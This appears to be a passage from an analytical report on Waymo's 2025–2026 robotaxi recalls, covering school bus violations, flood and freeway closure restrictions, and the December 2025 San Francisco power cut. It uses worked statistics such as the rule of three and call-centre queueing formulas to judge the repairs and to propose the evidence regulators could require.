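Suppose a company logs every time one of its cars encounters a school bus stopped with its signals on. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 8 | 30 |
| Encounters with stopped buses | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Violations found | 40 | 75 |
| Share of all violations found | 35% | 65% |
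| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A regulator with only the raw counts would see violations rise from 40 before the repair to 75 after it. But the cars met seven and a half times as many buses in the later period, so the company could truthfully reply that the number of violations per bus encountered had fallen by 75%.

If detection improved after the repair, the true violation rate would have fallen by more than the recorded rate. For example, if the company found half of the violations before the repair and 90% afterwards, the true rates would be 4.0 and about 0.6 per 1,000, a fall of 86%.

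The violation rate can also fall when the cars drive exactly as before. For example, a fleet might commit 4 violations per 1,000 encounters when the bus is oncoming, across several lanes, but only 0.2 when the car is directly behind the bus. If the two types are equally common, the overall rate is 2.1. If the company then expands into suburbs with narrower roads, and oncoming buses drop to a tenth of encounters, the overall rate falls to about 0.6. Anyone judging a repair should therefore compare similar encounters, preferably in the same cities.

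NHTSA may already have the number of encounters up to December 2025 because of its request that month. It would need the same figure for 2026, broken down by release, to judge the repair.

### The rule of three

Waymo's claim about citations concerns an event that did not happen, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose that a car has the same small probability *p* of passing a bus illegally at each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The probability of no violation in one encounter is 1 − *p*, so the probability of none in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

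To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly look for the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation give a 95% upper limit of about one violation per 1,000 encounters. The true rate could well be zero, but if it were higher than this limit, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time.

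A driverless fleet's encounters with school buses are less independent than the rule assumes. A thousand encounters with the same bus at the same stop provide much less evidence than a thousand with different buses on different streets. The rule also assumes that *p* stays constant, but a new software release can change it overnight.

### What "no citations since March" can show

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week. At a cautious 2,000 a week, the fleet would have had about 64,000 encounters in the 32 weeks from the start of April to early November. If every violation led to a citation, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one violation in 21,000 encounters, which would be an excellent result.

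Much of that evidence has to be discounted. Schools in Austin were open for only about 20 of those weeks because of the summer holiday. The figure for encounters may include buses that were driving normally. Many buses have no stop-arm cameras, and on those that do, someone has to review the footage and decide to issue a citation. In the table, the number of school weeks is a rough estimate and the last three fractions are invented.

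| Adjustment | Encounters that count as evidence | Upper limit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None: 32 weeks at 2,000 a week | 64,000 | 0.05 |
| Only the 20 school weeks | 40,000 | 0.08 |
| Half the buses had stopped with their signals on | 20,000 | 0.15 |
| A quarter of those had cameras | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| 80% of filmed violations led to a citation | Equivalent to 4,000 | 0.75 |

The final limit is about 16 times weaker than the original. On these assumptions, Waymo's cars could have passed about 15 stopped buses illegally in the 20 school weeks and still had a one-in-20 chance of receiving no citations.

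Not every violation leads to a citation, and Waymo received none for the first known event in its recall report to NHTSA. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools usually depend on the police to issue citations, which adds another stage at which a case can be dropped. Blad also reported in January that Los Angeles had no documented incidents. Waymo has a large fleet there, so the lack of documented incidents may mean that its cars behave better around Los Angeles buses or that fewer people are checking.

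Austin is a much stronger test because all its buses have cameras. The district recorded about 1.5 violations per school week up to 14 November 2025, and roughly 0.9 from then until mid-January. These numbers are too small to show that the November repair helped. Even if nothing had changed, a drop at least that large would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time.

The period since March looks far better. Austin recorded no violations in 20 school weeks, so the rule of three, which also works for weeks, gives an upper limit of 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week. That is a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. If the winter rate had continued, Austin should have recorded almost 20 violations, and chance cannot plausibly explain why it recorded none.

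This is good evidence for Waymo, provided that the district kept reviewing its footage, the cars kept meeting a similar number of buses and no more citations are coming. But it is evidence only that behaviour had improved by the spring, and Waymo hasn't said when it made its "significant improvements". NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. Judging by the public record, it is most likely that the November repair did not end the violations and that a later change, perhaps a new release or better instructions for remote assistants, did much more to reduce them.

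### A test to set before the next repair

Waymo wants to discuss how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to St-Pierre. This is reasonable, because a recall treats a repair as a single change with a completion date, and Waymo may have altered its cars' behaviour around school buses several times since November 2025. But repeated changes make it more important to decide in advance what would count as a successful repair. Waymo wrote in its recall report that it had sent out the update after "successful validation", without defining success. It also said that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), but it gave no number that a later result could contradict.

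NHTSA does not normally approve repairs in advance, but it could tell a company before a repair goes out what evidence it will want before closing the matter. For school buses, the company would log every encounter with a bus that had its red lights flashing or stop arm out. Each entry would include the location, the position of the bus, the car's software release and map, any remote assistance, and whether the car stayed stopped until the signals were off.

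The log also needs to cover school buses that the driving software didn't recognise. If the software misclassifies a school bus as a lorry, the car may pass it illegally without recording either an encounter or a violation, and the rate of violations per encounter would then leave out the worst failures. School districts know where and when their buses stop, so the company could compare its logs with their schedules and search the stored images for buses that the software missed.

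Suppose the rate before the repair was 2 violations per 1,000 encounters, as in the invented example, and NHTSA wanted 95% confidence that the new rate was below 0.2. By the rule of three, the company would need 15,000 encounters without a violation. If there was one violation, it would need about 24,000 encounters. At 1,000 encounters with stopped buses a week, that would take 15 or 24 school weeks.

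NHTSA could also set the threshold at the rate for human drivers, but this might be too lenient, since the NTSB counted five other vehicles passing the bus on 12 January.

Fifteen weeks is far too long to hold back an urgent repair, so the company could send it out as soon as it passed simulation, while the recall stayed open until the road results were in. Keeping the recall open would also preserve California's power to suspend cars with an open recall. As an early warning, NHTSA and the company could agree beforehand that two or more violations in the first 1,000 encounters would keep the cars away from school buses until engineers had found the cause. If the true rate were 0.2 per 1,000, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

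A fleet that updates every few weeks will probably change its software several times during the wait. Restarting the count after every update would mean the test never finished, while ignoring the updates would defeat its purpose. A reasonable compromise is to run the stored encounters through each new release. The count continues if the cars still stay put and restarts if the release changes their decisions at school buses.

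Waymo has to do most of the counting, since nobody else has the logs, but outsiders can estimate how much it misses. Suppose Waymo finds 20 violations near buses with cameras, the school districts find 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Waymo has found 8 of the districts' 10, or 80%, so the true total is probably about 25. This estimate would be too low if both lists tended to miss the same violations, for example in heavy rain. NHTSA should therefore have independent reviewers watch a random sample of the encounters that Waymo marked as lawful.

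## Flooded roads and freeway work zones, 2026: changing behaviour by changing where cars may drive

Waymo tried to fix its school bus problem with new driving software. When one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company instead changed where and when the fleet could drive. A restriction can protect people the same day, whereas software takes weeks to write, test and send out. But the cars may be no better at handling the hazard, and the company eventually has to decide that it can safely lift the restriction. Waymo restricted and then reopened freeway driving twice in 2026, and both times some of its cars later drove into closed lanes.

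### The flood recall

On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The company tightened the fleet's operating limits the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

The car detected the water, and its software slowed the car but didn't stop it. The right choice isn't always obvious, because sensors show the water's surface better than its depth, and a car that stops in a 40 mph lane for every large puddle may get hit from behind. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software misjudged the depth or gave too much weight to keeping moving.

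Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes Waymo's response as a software update. Waymo describes weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. It hasn't published the details, but such controls probably combine forecasts with a list of roads that tend to flood. When a road's flood risk is high enough, the routing system would treat it as closed, and Waymo would reroute the car or decline the trip. None of this would require changing the networks that drive the car.

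The number of cars that drive into floods depends on how often the fleet meets a flooded road and how likely a car is to drive in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet would meet 200 flooded fast roads in a stormy month and that cars would drive into one in ten, or 20. If the new limits prevented 95% of these encounters, the fleet would meet ten flooded roads and drive into one. To match that, a software repair would have to cut the chance of driving in from 10% to 0.5%, and engineers could not write and test such a repair in an afternoon.

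However, the protection depends on the accuracy of the forecasts and the list of roads. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and a car that meets it will presumably slow down and drive in, as happened on 20 April. The limits also push cars onto other streets, some of which can flood too. And because the limits keep cars away from floods, Waymo gets less evidence about whether its cars would now stop for one.

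### Why a software version number would not reveal the change

An investigator might find that a car drove through a dip in the road in heavy rain on 19 April but took a longer route around it on 21 April, although both logs show the same software release. The release can't explain the difference. An analyst who compared releases might even credit the next one with a fall in flood events that the operating limits had caused.

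Waymo's school bus recall report to NHTSA described the affected cars as having since received updated software. Its flood recall report covered the fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving system as it stood "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so the date of those changes separates the defective product from the temporarily repaired one.

California already keeps dated records of the outer limits on where driverless cars may operate. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, cites an expanded operational design domain that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. Within those limits, Waymo can close roads to its cars and reopen them without asking permission. A useful record would cover these smaller changes too. The table suggests what such a record should contain and compares this with what Waymo made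 public about 20 April.

| What the record should hold | Why an investigator needs it | What Waymo's flood report gives |
|---|---|---|
| The closed roads, as a saved map | To check whether a car should have been there | Only "higher-speed" roads with a raised risk of flooding |
| The trigger, with its threshold and source of data | To rerun the decision with that day's weather | "Weather-related" controls, with no thresholds |
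| When the limit began and ended, and when each car received it | To tell a missing limit from one that failed | The date for all 3,791 vehicles, but no times |
| Instructions for cars already on the road | A car may be inside an area when it closes | Nothing |
| The event behind the change, and who approved it | To connect the limit to a known fault | The event, but no named committee or person |
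| Trips and miles moved elsewhere | To calculate rates before and after | Nothing |
| The test for lifting the limit, and its result | To judge whether reopening was justified | Only that Waymo is developing a final repair |

Waymo must already store most of this record in some form, since its cars need the limits to operate within them. The record would also be tiny compared with the sensor data. Waymo may have reasons to keep the thresholds confidential, but it has little reason to withhold them from NHTSA. It also has little reason to hide which roads its cars avoid in the rain, since anyone could work that out by watching.

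### Flooding after the restrictions

Some cars still drove into floodwater despite the new limits. SFist (2026) reported on 22 May that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. One robotaxi had stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026).

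These events don't necessarily show that the April limits were badly designed. The rain may have come faster than forecast, or the roads may have been slower ones that the recall did not cover. With a dated record, an investigator could find out in minutes whether the car drove on a road the limits covered, which would be a routing failure, or whether Waymo had drawn the limits too narrowly. In May, Waymo applied a much blunter version of the same measure and stopped driving in those cities altogether.

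NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that its report lacked the required description of a remedy and that it had to file an amended one. By early December, more than seven months after the car drove into the water, there was no public sign that Waymo had done so. Waymo may well have improved how its cars respond to floods in the meantime, but it has not said that the fleet can do without the limits.

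### Phoenix in April and the Bay Area in May

On the day of the flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee also began meeting about freeways. Six Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had taken "operational mitigations" to improve the cars' awareness of and response to closures, according to Waymo's amended recall report to NHTSA. These presumably included loading planned closures into the system that chooses the cars' routes.

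Restricting where cars may drive works if the company knows about the closure and the whole road or ramp is shut. It helps less when only some lanes are closed. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo wrote that the automated driving system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

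Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as several lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). His account fits the first explanation, that the car moves into the coned-off lane to get away from merging traffic, but one passenger's impression isn't enough to confirm it. If that explanation is right, the fault resembled the one in the school bus recall, where the software also gave a sensible aim too high a priority.

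Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and by 22 May had announced that it was taking its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Phoenix's inclusion implies that Waymo had lifted at least some of the April restrictions there within a month of imposing them.

### The June repair and the return to freeways

Waymo took a day to restrict freeway driving and four weeks to start sending out a software fix. The Safety Board first discussed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information, then decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo sent out the fix between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

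In its first report to NHTSA, Waymo said little more than that the repair would "enhance" the cars' performance around construction zones. The amended version of 2 July is much more specific. The new software was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards, slow the car down when it might be inside one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo may have made this last change in reaction to a ride in May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a robotaxi carried a couple through a construction zone at speed with police in pursuit.

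Some of the published dates conflict, but most of these conflicts have simple explanations. The first freeway report is dated 17 June and describes the repair as still to come, although Waymo began the rollout on 16 June. Waymo probably wrote the report before the rollout, since NHTSA (2026) dated it 12 June. The flood report has a similar gap, between 1 May in NHTSA's letter and 6 May on the form.

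Sources also give two dates for the reopening. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, nearly five weeks after the date in Waymo's filing. Waymo most likely began with cars that were empty or carrying its own staff and admitted the public later. If so, that was a sensible precaution, and Waymo would have collected useful evidence in those weeks. It has not published any. Gizmodo quotes Waymo as saying it was resuming freeway operations "across its entire service area, including areas with construction". Waymo could instead have reopened the freeways but kept its cars away from known roadworks for a few more months.

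### October and November

Waymo's next recall report lists eight more cases, between 1 October and 6 November, in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, Waymo made an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins. Wilkins calls this a software update, but the wording suggests a measure to keep cars away from closures, like the weather controls in April. Three days after the update, three Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that were marked as closed with cones.

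These were almost certainly the three cars that California's DMV says entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the event to 5 November, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes 9 November from the recall documents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places the event in the previous week, which fits only the later date. If it happened on 9 November, the cars drove into the closure despite having the latest measure, which they would not have had on 5 November.

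According to Rivers, the next incident happened a day later on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars spread across the lanes to slow or hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass, moving briefly onto the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. This closure had no cones, but the car had again tried to use a stretch of road that was temporarily closed.

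On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California freeways, under both its commercial permit and its driverless testing permit. The public learned of the order on 17 November. Waymo then announced that it had stopped driverless freeway service everywhere else too, although the DMV has no power outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

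Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Recall 26E086 concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the second concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer at an intersection before something blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped, so the car presumably moved off once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished repairing this fault on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

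Each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation ADS. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, lists an early report of 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation. As of 30 November, Waymo was still developing the final repair for closed lanes, and the interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

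### Restricting, repairing, reopening and recurring

Waymo went through a similar cycle several times in seven months.

| Entries into closed lanes | Restriction | What Waymo changed | Reopening | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Freeway limits, after meetings from 20 April | Handling of planned closures | At least partly by 19 May | 7 entries in the Bay Area on 18 May |
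| 7 in the Bay Area, 18 May | Freeway pause from 19 May | Software, planned closures and remote assistance | Operations from 25 June, public rides from 29 July | 8 entries from 1 October to 6 November |
| 8 from 1 October to 6 November | No general pause announced | An update on 6 November to reduce exposure | Freeways had stayed open | 3 entries on 9 November |
| 3 on 9 November, then the traffic break | California's order of 11 November; Waymo's pause elsewhere | Final repair in development | Not yet | |

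Each change seems to have responded closely to the failures just before it. After the Phoenix cars drove into planned closures, Waymo improved how it handled planned closures, but the next cars to fail drove between cones. Waymo then taught the software to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight. About three months after operation resumed, cars began entering construction zones again. Engineers naturally work this way, and each repair may have done what they intended, but a company that repairs only the latest version of a problem will keep finding new versions on public roads.

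The autumn entries have several possible explanations. The June software may never have been good enough, and a summer of driving may have been too short to show that. A later release may have made the software worse, which would be the hardest cause for outsiders to detect because Waymo hasn't said which release each car was running. The cars may also have met more closures, or more difficult ones, as the fleet grew. Waymo could distinguish between the first two explanations by resimulating the autumn encounters with the June software.

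The problem may also extend beyond construction zones. Waymo's cars had trouble in the same autumn with cones, a line of patrol cars and an officer's raised hand, all of which mean that a road's normal rules no longer apply. These could be separate faults, but a driving system that gives too much weight to the road's usual layout and too little to temporary instructions would produce all three.

The counts don't show much improvement either. Waymo's reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is rough, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars met, and it mentions "other events" in May without listing them. If the cars met far more closures in the autumn, their chance of entering any given one could have fallen a lot.

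The entries also came in clusters. Five cars failed in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on 9 November. If the cars on each of those days met the same closure, the spring total of 13 represents only about three separate failures, and the first car's mistake did not stop later cars from repeating it. Waymo could reduce this risk without solving the underlying problem by closing a stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet within minutes of a car detecting cones on both sides, or of a remote assistant seeing that a car has entered a work zone.

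Waymo responded more slowly in the autumn than in the spring. In May it closed the freeways to its cars the day after seven entries. In October and early November there were eight entries before the update of 6 November, and Waymo kept the freeways open after it. The eight entries should probably have caused more alarm than the seven in May, because they suggested that the June repair was failing in more than one place. They may have caused less because they were spread over five weeks rather than one day.

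### Isolated incidents or a pattern?

Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and described the circumstances behind the closed-lane recall as unusual. It reported no collisions or injuries from them. It was providing about half a million trips a week, so 11 entries in 40 days is roughly one for every 260,000 trips. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in May. In a statement that Fox News carried in June, it said it had done so voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators.

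Some of this is persuasive, since the wider pause in November lost Waymo business in places where no regulator had ordered a pause. But most trips never encounter a closed freeway lane, and Waymo hasn't published how often its cars drive into one when they encounter it.

The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that these entries are safe. With 11 entries and no collision, the chance of a collision at each entry could be as high as about one in four. Adding the 13 spring entries, for which Waymo's report also mentions no collision, lowers that upper limit to about one in eight. Some closed lanes may have been empty where the cars entered, but a car that enters at speed where people are working on foot could kill several of them.

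Waymo also cites its overall safety record, which by its own figures includes 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is a good reason not to ban the fleet, but, as with school buses, it doesn't help much in judging one hazard. Fox News notes that Waymo's safety figures focus on surface streets, and the version it cites runs only to December 2025, a month after public freeway rides began.

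The DMV found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" by the company's vehicles "into active construction zones". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries. The first time cars enter a closure, a regulator can reasonably accept the company's explanation and let it try a repair. If it happens again after the repair, the explanation was incomplete, the repair was inadequate, or the company's tests could not show whether the repair worked. Any of these gives the regulator reason to doubt the company's next assurance, even if nobody has been hurt.

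A freeway ban also creates safety risks. It moves driverless cars onto surface streets, which have junctions, pedestrians and cyclists, and some passengers will switch to human drivers because the trip takes longer. Freeways generally have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. A long ban could therefore do some harm that nobody would notice, because it would be scattered across ordinary crashes. The DMV was still right to act in November, because Waymo had just tried a narrower measure and it had failed within three days.

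### What Waymo has to prove before it can reopen

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* gives the fullest account of the state's conditions. The table compares those conditions with the public basis for the summer reopening.

| | June and July | Since 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Waymo, as far as the public record shows | The DMV in California; Waymo elsewhere |
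| Hazards covered | Freeway construction zones, including emergency vehicles in them | Construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the operational design domain |
| Evidence | A description of the changes and the dates of the rollout | Proof that the cars can safely detect and respond to these hazards |
| Published results | None | None so far |
| Published pass mark | None | None |
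| If doubts remain | Waymo chooses what to do | The restriction stays |

The biggest change is that Waymo now has to convince the DMV. In the summer, Waymo reported that it had installed software "designed to" improve performance, which describes the engineers' intent, but the DMV wants evidence of how the cars behave. The DMV's conditions are also broader, which makes sense if cones, patrol cars and hand signals are versions of the same problem. But it has not published a numerical target for Waymo, so outsiders may find it hard to judge a decision to reopen roads to its cars.

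Waymo should first test the proposed release on all 24 listed entries. A release that still enters any of those lanes is not ready. Passing would prove less, because the engineers will have built the repair around these known cases. Waymo should therefore also test the release on closures the engineers did not see during development, with different cone layouts, missing signs, darkness and patrol cars.

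Test drives with specialists aboard can supply real encounters with work zones, but a good specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane, so a drive without such an entry shows very little about the software. Engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done after each takeover and count likely entries as failures. They should also compare the cars' logs with the state's published list of lane closures to find any work zones the software drove past without recognising. As with school buses, repeated passes of the same cones should count for little more than one test, so collecting enough separate closures could take months.

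The DMV could reopen freeways to Waymo in stages, first allowing a few dozen cars on freeways with no scheduled roadworks, then allowing them on freeways with planned closures, and only later admitting the whole fleet. Each stage would need a minimum number of encounters with work zones as well as a minimum number of days, because the DMV would learn very little from a month with few closures. If one car enters a closed work zone, that stretch of road should close to every Waymo at once. Waymo already needs a system that can react almost that fast to meet California's two-minute rule for emergency areas.

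## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: many cars failing from one cause

On Saturday 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco together blocked streets across the city. They were doing roughly what Waymo had designed them to do, whereas its freeway problems came from cars that did the wrong thing.

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that it should go, and waits at the junction until someone answers.

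### What happened on 20 December

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission most of this chronology in a filing of 30 January.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the next few hours |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
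| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking its cars or calling them back |
| Sunday 21 December | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

The city says the problems started earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. A separate Fortune (2025) story also describes cars stopping on Saturday afternoon. Waymo could settle when the problems began by publishing the number of stops in each hour, but it has released only a total.

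Waymo told the hearing that requests built up because its cars met more junctions without working traffic lights as the power cut continued. Nightfall may also have contributed. The sun sets in San Francisco at about 4:55 p.m. in late December, so the surge began just as the unlit streets were getting dark. Waymo hasn't said whether darkness lowered its cars' confidence, though it could check by comparing requests per crossing at 3 p.m. and 5:30 p.m.

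Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car, by the commission's definition, could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

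More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo had to retrieve the rest. Few cars were therefore permanently stuck, but the percentage doesn't measure how long they were in the way. Even if every stop had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the total would be 53 hours. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel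 Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's management himself. KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage* quotes him as wanting a direct line to the company in future.

### How the queue got out of hand

Requesting human confirmation is sensible when the traffic lights fail at one junction, because only a few cars send requests and someone answers within seconds, before anyone else notices. In a citywide power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software encounter failed lights and all send requests to the same group of people.

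Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 remote assistants are on duty and each takes one minute to answer a request. Together they can clear 10 requests a minute. In general, *n* assistants who each need *s* minutes per answer can clear *n*/*s* requests a minute. If requests arrive at that rate or faster, the queue has no stable length.

Even before that point, waits become long because requests arrive unevenly. The table uses Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some answers take longer than others.

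| Requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Average wait in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 9.9 | 99% | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

When the wait is 1.5 seconds, a 50% increase in requests would make it more than 25 times as long, and a further 11% increase would overload the system. A manager who sees the short wait could therefore overestimate the spare capacity.

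Suppose a power cut raises requests to 15 a minute. The queue would grow by five cars every minute. After 55 minutes, which is how long Waymo took to suspend rides once requests had surged, 275 cars would be waiting, and a car joining the queue would wait about 27 minutes. If requests then fell back to six a minute, the staff would need another 69 minutes to clear the queue. If the company had acted after 10 minutes, only 50 cars would have been waiting, and the staff could have cleared them in under 13 minutes.

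A real fleet's queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests and the company eventually runs out of moving cars, but the waiting cars still hold up the traffic behind them. Other effects make the queue worse than in the example. For instance, if a chaotic junction takes 90 seconds to assess instead of 60, the same 10 people can handle fewer than seven requests a minute.

The order in which assistants answer the cars' requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive could tell the first car to go when it can't move until the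 fifth one does. Smith also speculates that poor handling of the queue could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

In February, Waymo had only about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet. At the hearing, Mahmood objected that some of them work in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference. Jain is probably right, since an extra tenth of a second of network delay hardly matters when cars are waiting for minutes. The number of assistants and the time each answer takes matter far more.

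### Why every car's log can look correct

In a hypothetical investigation, an investigator has the complete log of one Waymo that blocked a junction for 14 minutes. The car detected a dark traffic signal, stopped, could not confirm with enough certainty that it should go, and requested confirmation from remote assistance. It crossed safely once it received an answer. Each step followed the design, so the investigator might reasonably write "slow response from remote assistance" and close the case.

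The assistant's record would look just as good. It might show correct answers all evening, each given within a minute of opening the request.

Resimulating the one car wouldn't help much either. If engineers changed the software so that this car crossed without asking, the junction would clear, but that wouldn't show that the car's caution was the cause, because the same caution had worked in smaller power cuts. If only that car had behaved differently, the queue would have been one request shorter and the rest of the city would have looked the same. To find the cause, engineers have to simulate all the cars together with the staff on duty and the streets the cars were blocking.

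Ordinary safety statistics can hide this kind of failure because they treat breakdowns as independent. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of being stuck at any moment. Usually about eight will be stuck, scattered around the city, and there will almost never be more than 30 by chance alone. If a power cut raises the chance to 30% for every car at once, about 240 will be stuck, many of them on the same few streets. The yearly average would barely change, because the power cut lasted only one evening.

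The rule had also become riskier as the fleet grew, even though no one had changed it. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the event, that it had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A small fleet asking for help at every doubtful junction might produce two requests a minute on a bad night. A fleet ten times larger would produce 20, and testing a single car would not reveal that increase.

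Waymo can fairly point out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the power cut would have caused gridlock even without them. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home. But Waymo's cars, unlike human drivers, relied on the same office for help in crossing dark junctions, so many could be delayed at once.

### Records of the fleet as a whole

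An investigator needs minute-by-minute records for the whole fleet, as well as a log for each car. The last column of this table shows what Waymo and public bodies have released about 20 December.

| Record | What it would help to settle | Public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Open requests each minute, by type and location | Whether the surge began at 5 p.m. or earlier, and whether one question caused it | "Approximately 5 PM", with no numbers |
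| Queue length and longest wait | When Waymo could have known that staff were falling behind | Nothing |
| Assistants on duty and time per answer | Whether more staff or fewer requests would have helped more | About 70 on duty for the whole fleet, as of February |
| Stopped cars by street and lane, with start and end times | Which routes the cars closed, and for how long | A total of 1,593 stops |
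| Emergency vehicles and buses held up | How much harm each blocked street did | A few cases from city officials |
| Alerts, decisions and calls to the city | Why suspending rides took until 5:55 p.m. | Approximate times and a partial explanation |

No organisation has all of this. Waymo knows where its cars stopped, and the city has ambulance dispatch records and bus positions. If they matched the two sets of records by time and place, they could find every bus that sat behind a stationary Waymo, including cases nobody filmed or complained about. They would have to allow for other traffic, since a bus on a jammed street might have been late anyway.

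The entry for decisions matters because part of the delay resulted from Waymo's own decisions. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Waymo also said that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons for waiting, but a record of the queue would show how quickly waiting made the backlog worse.

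### What regulators asked for

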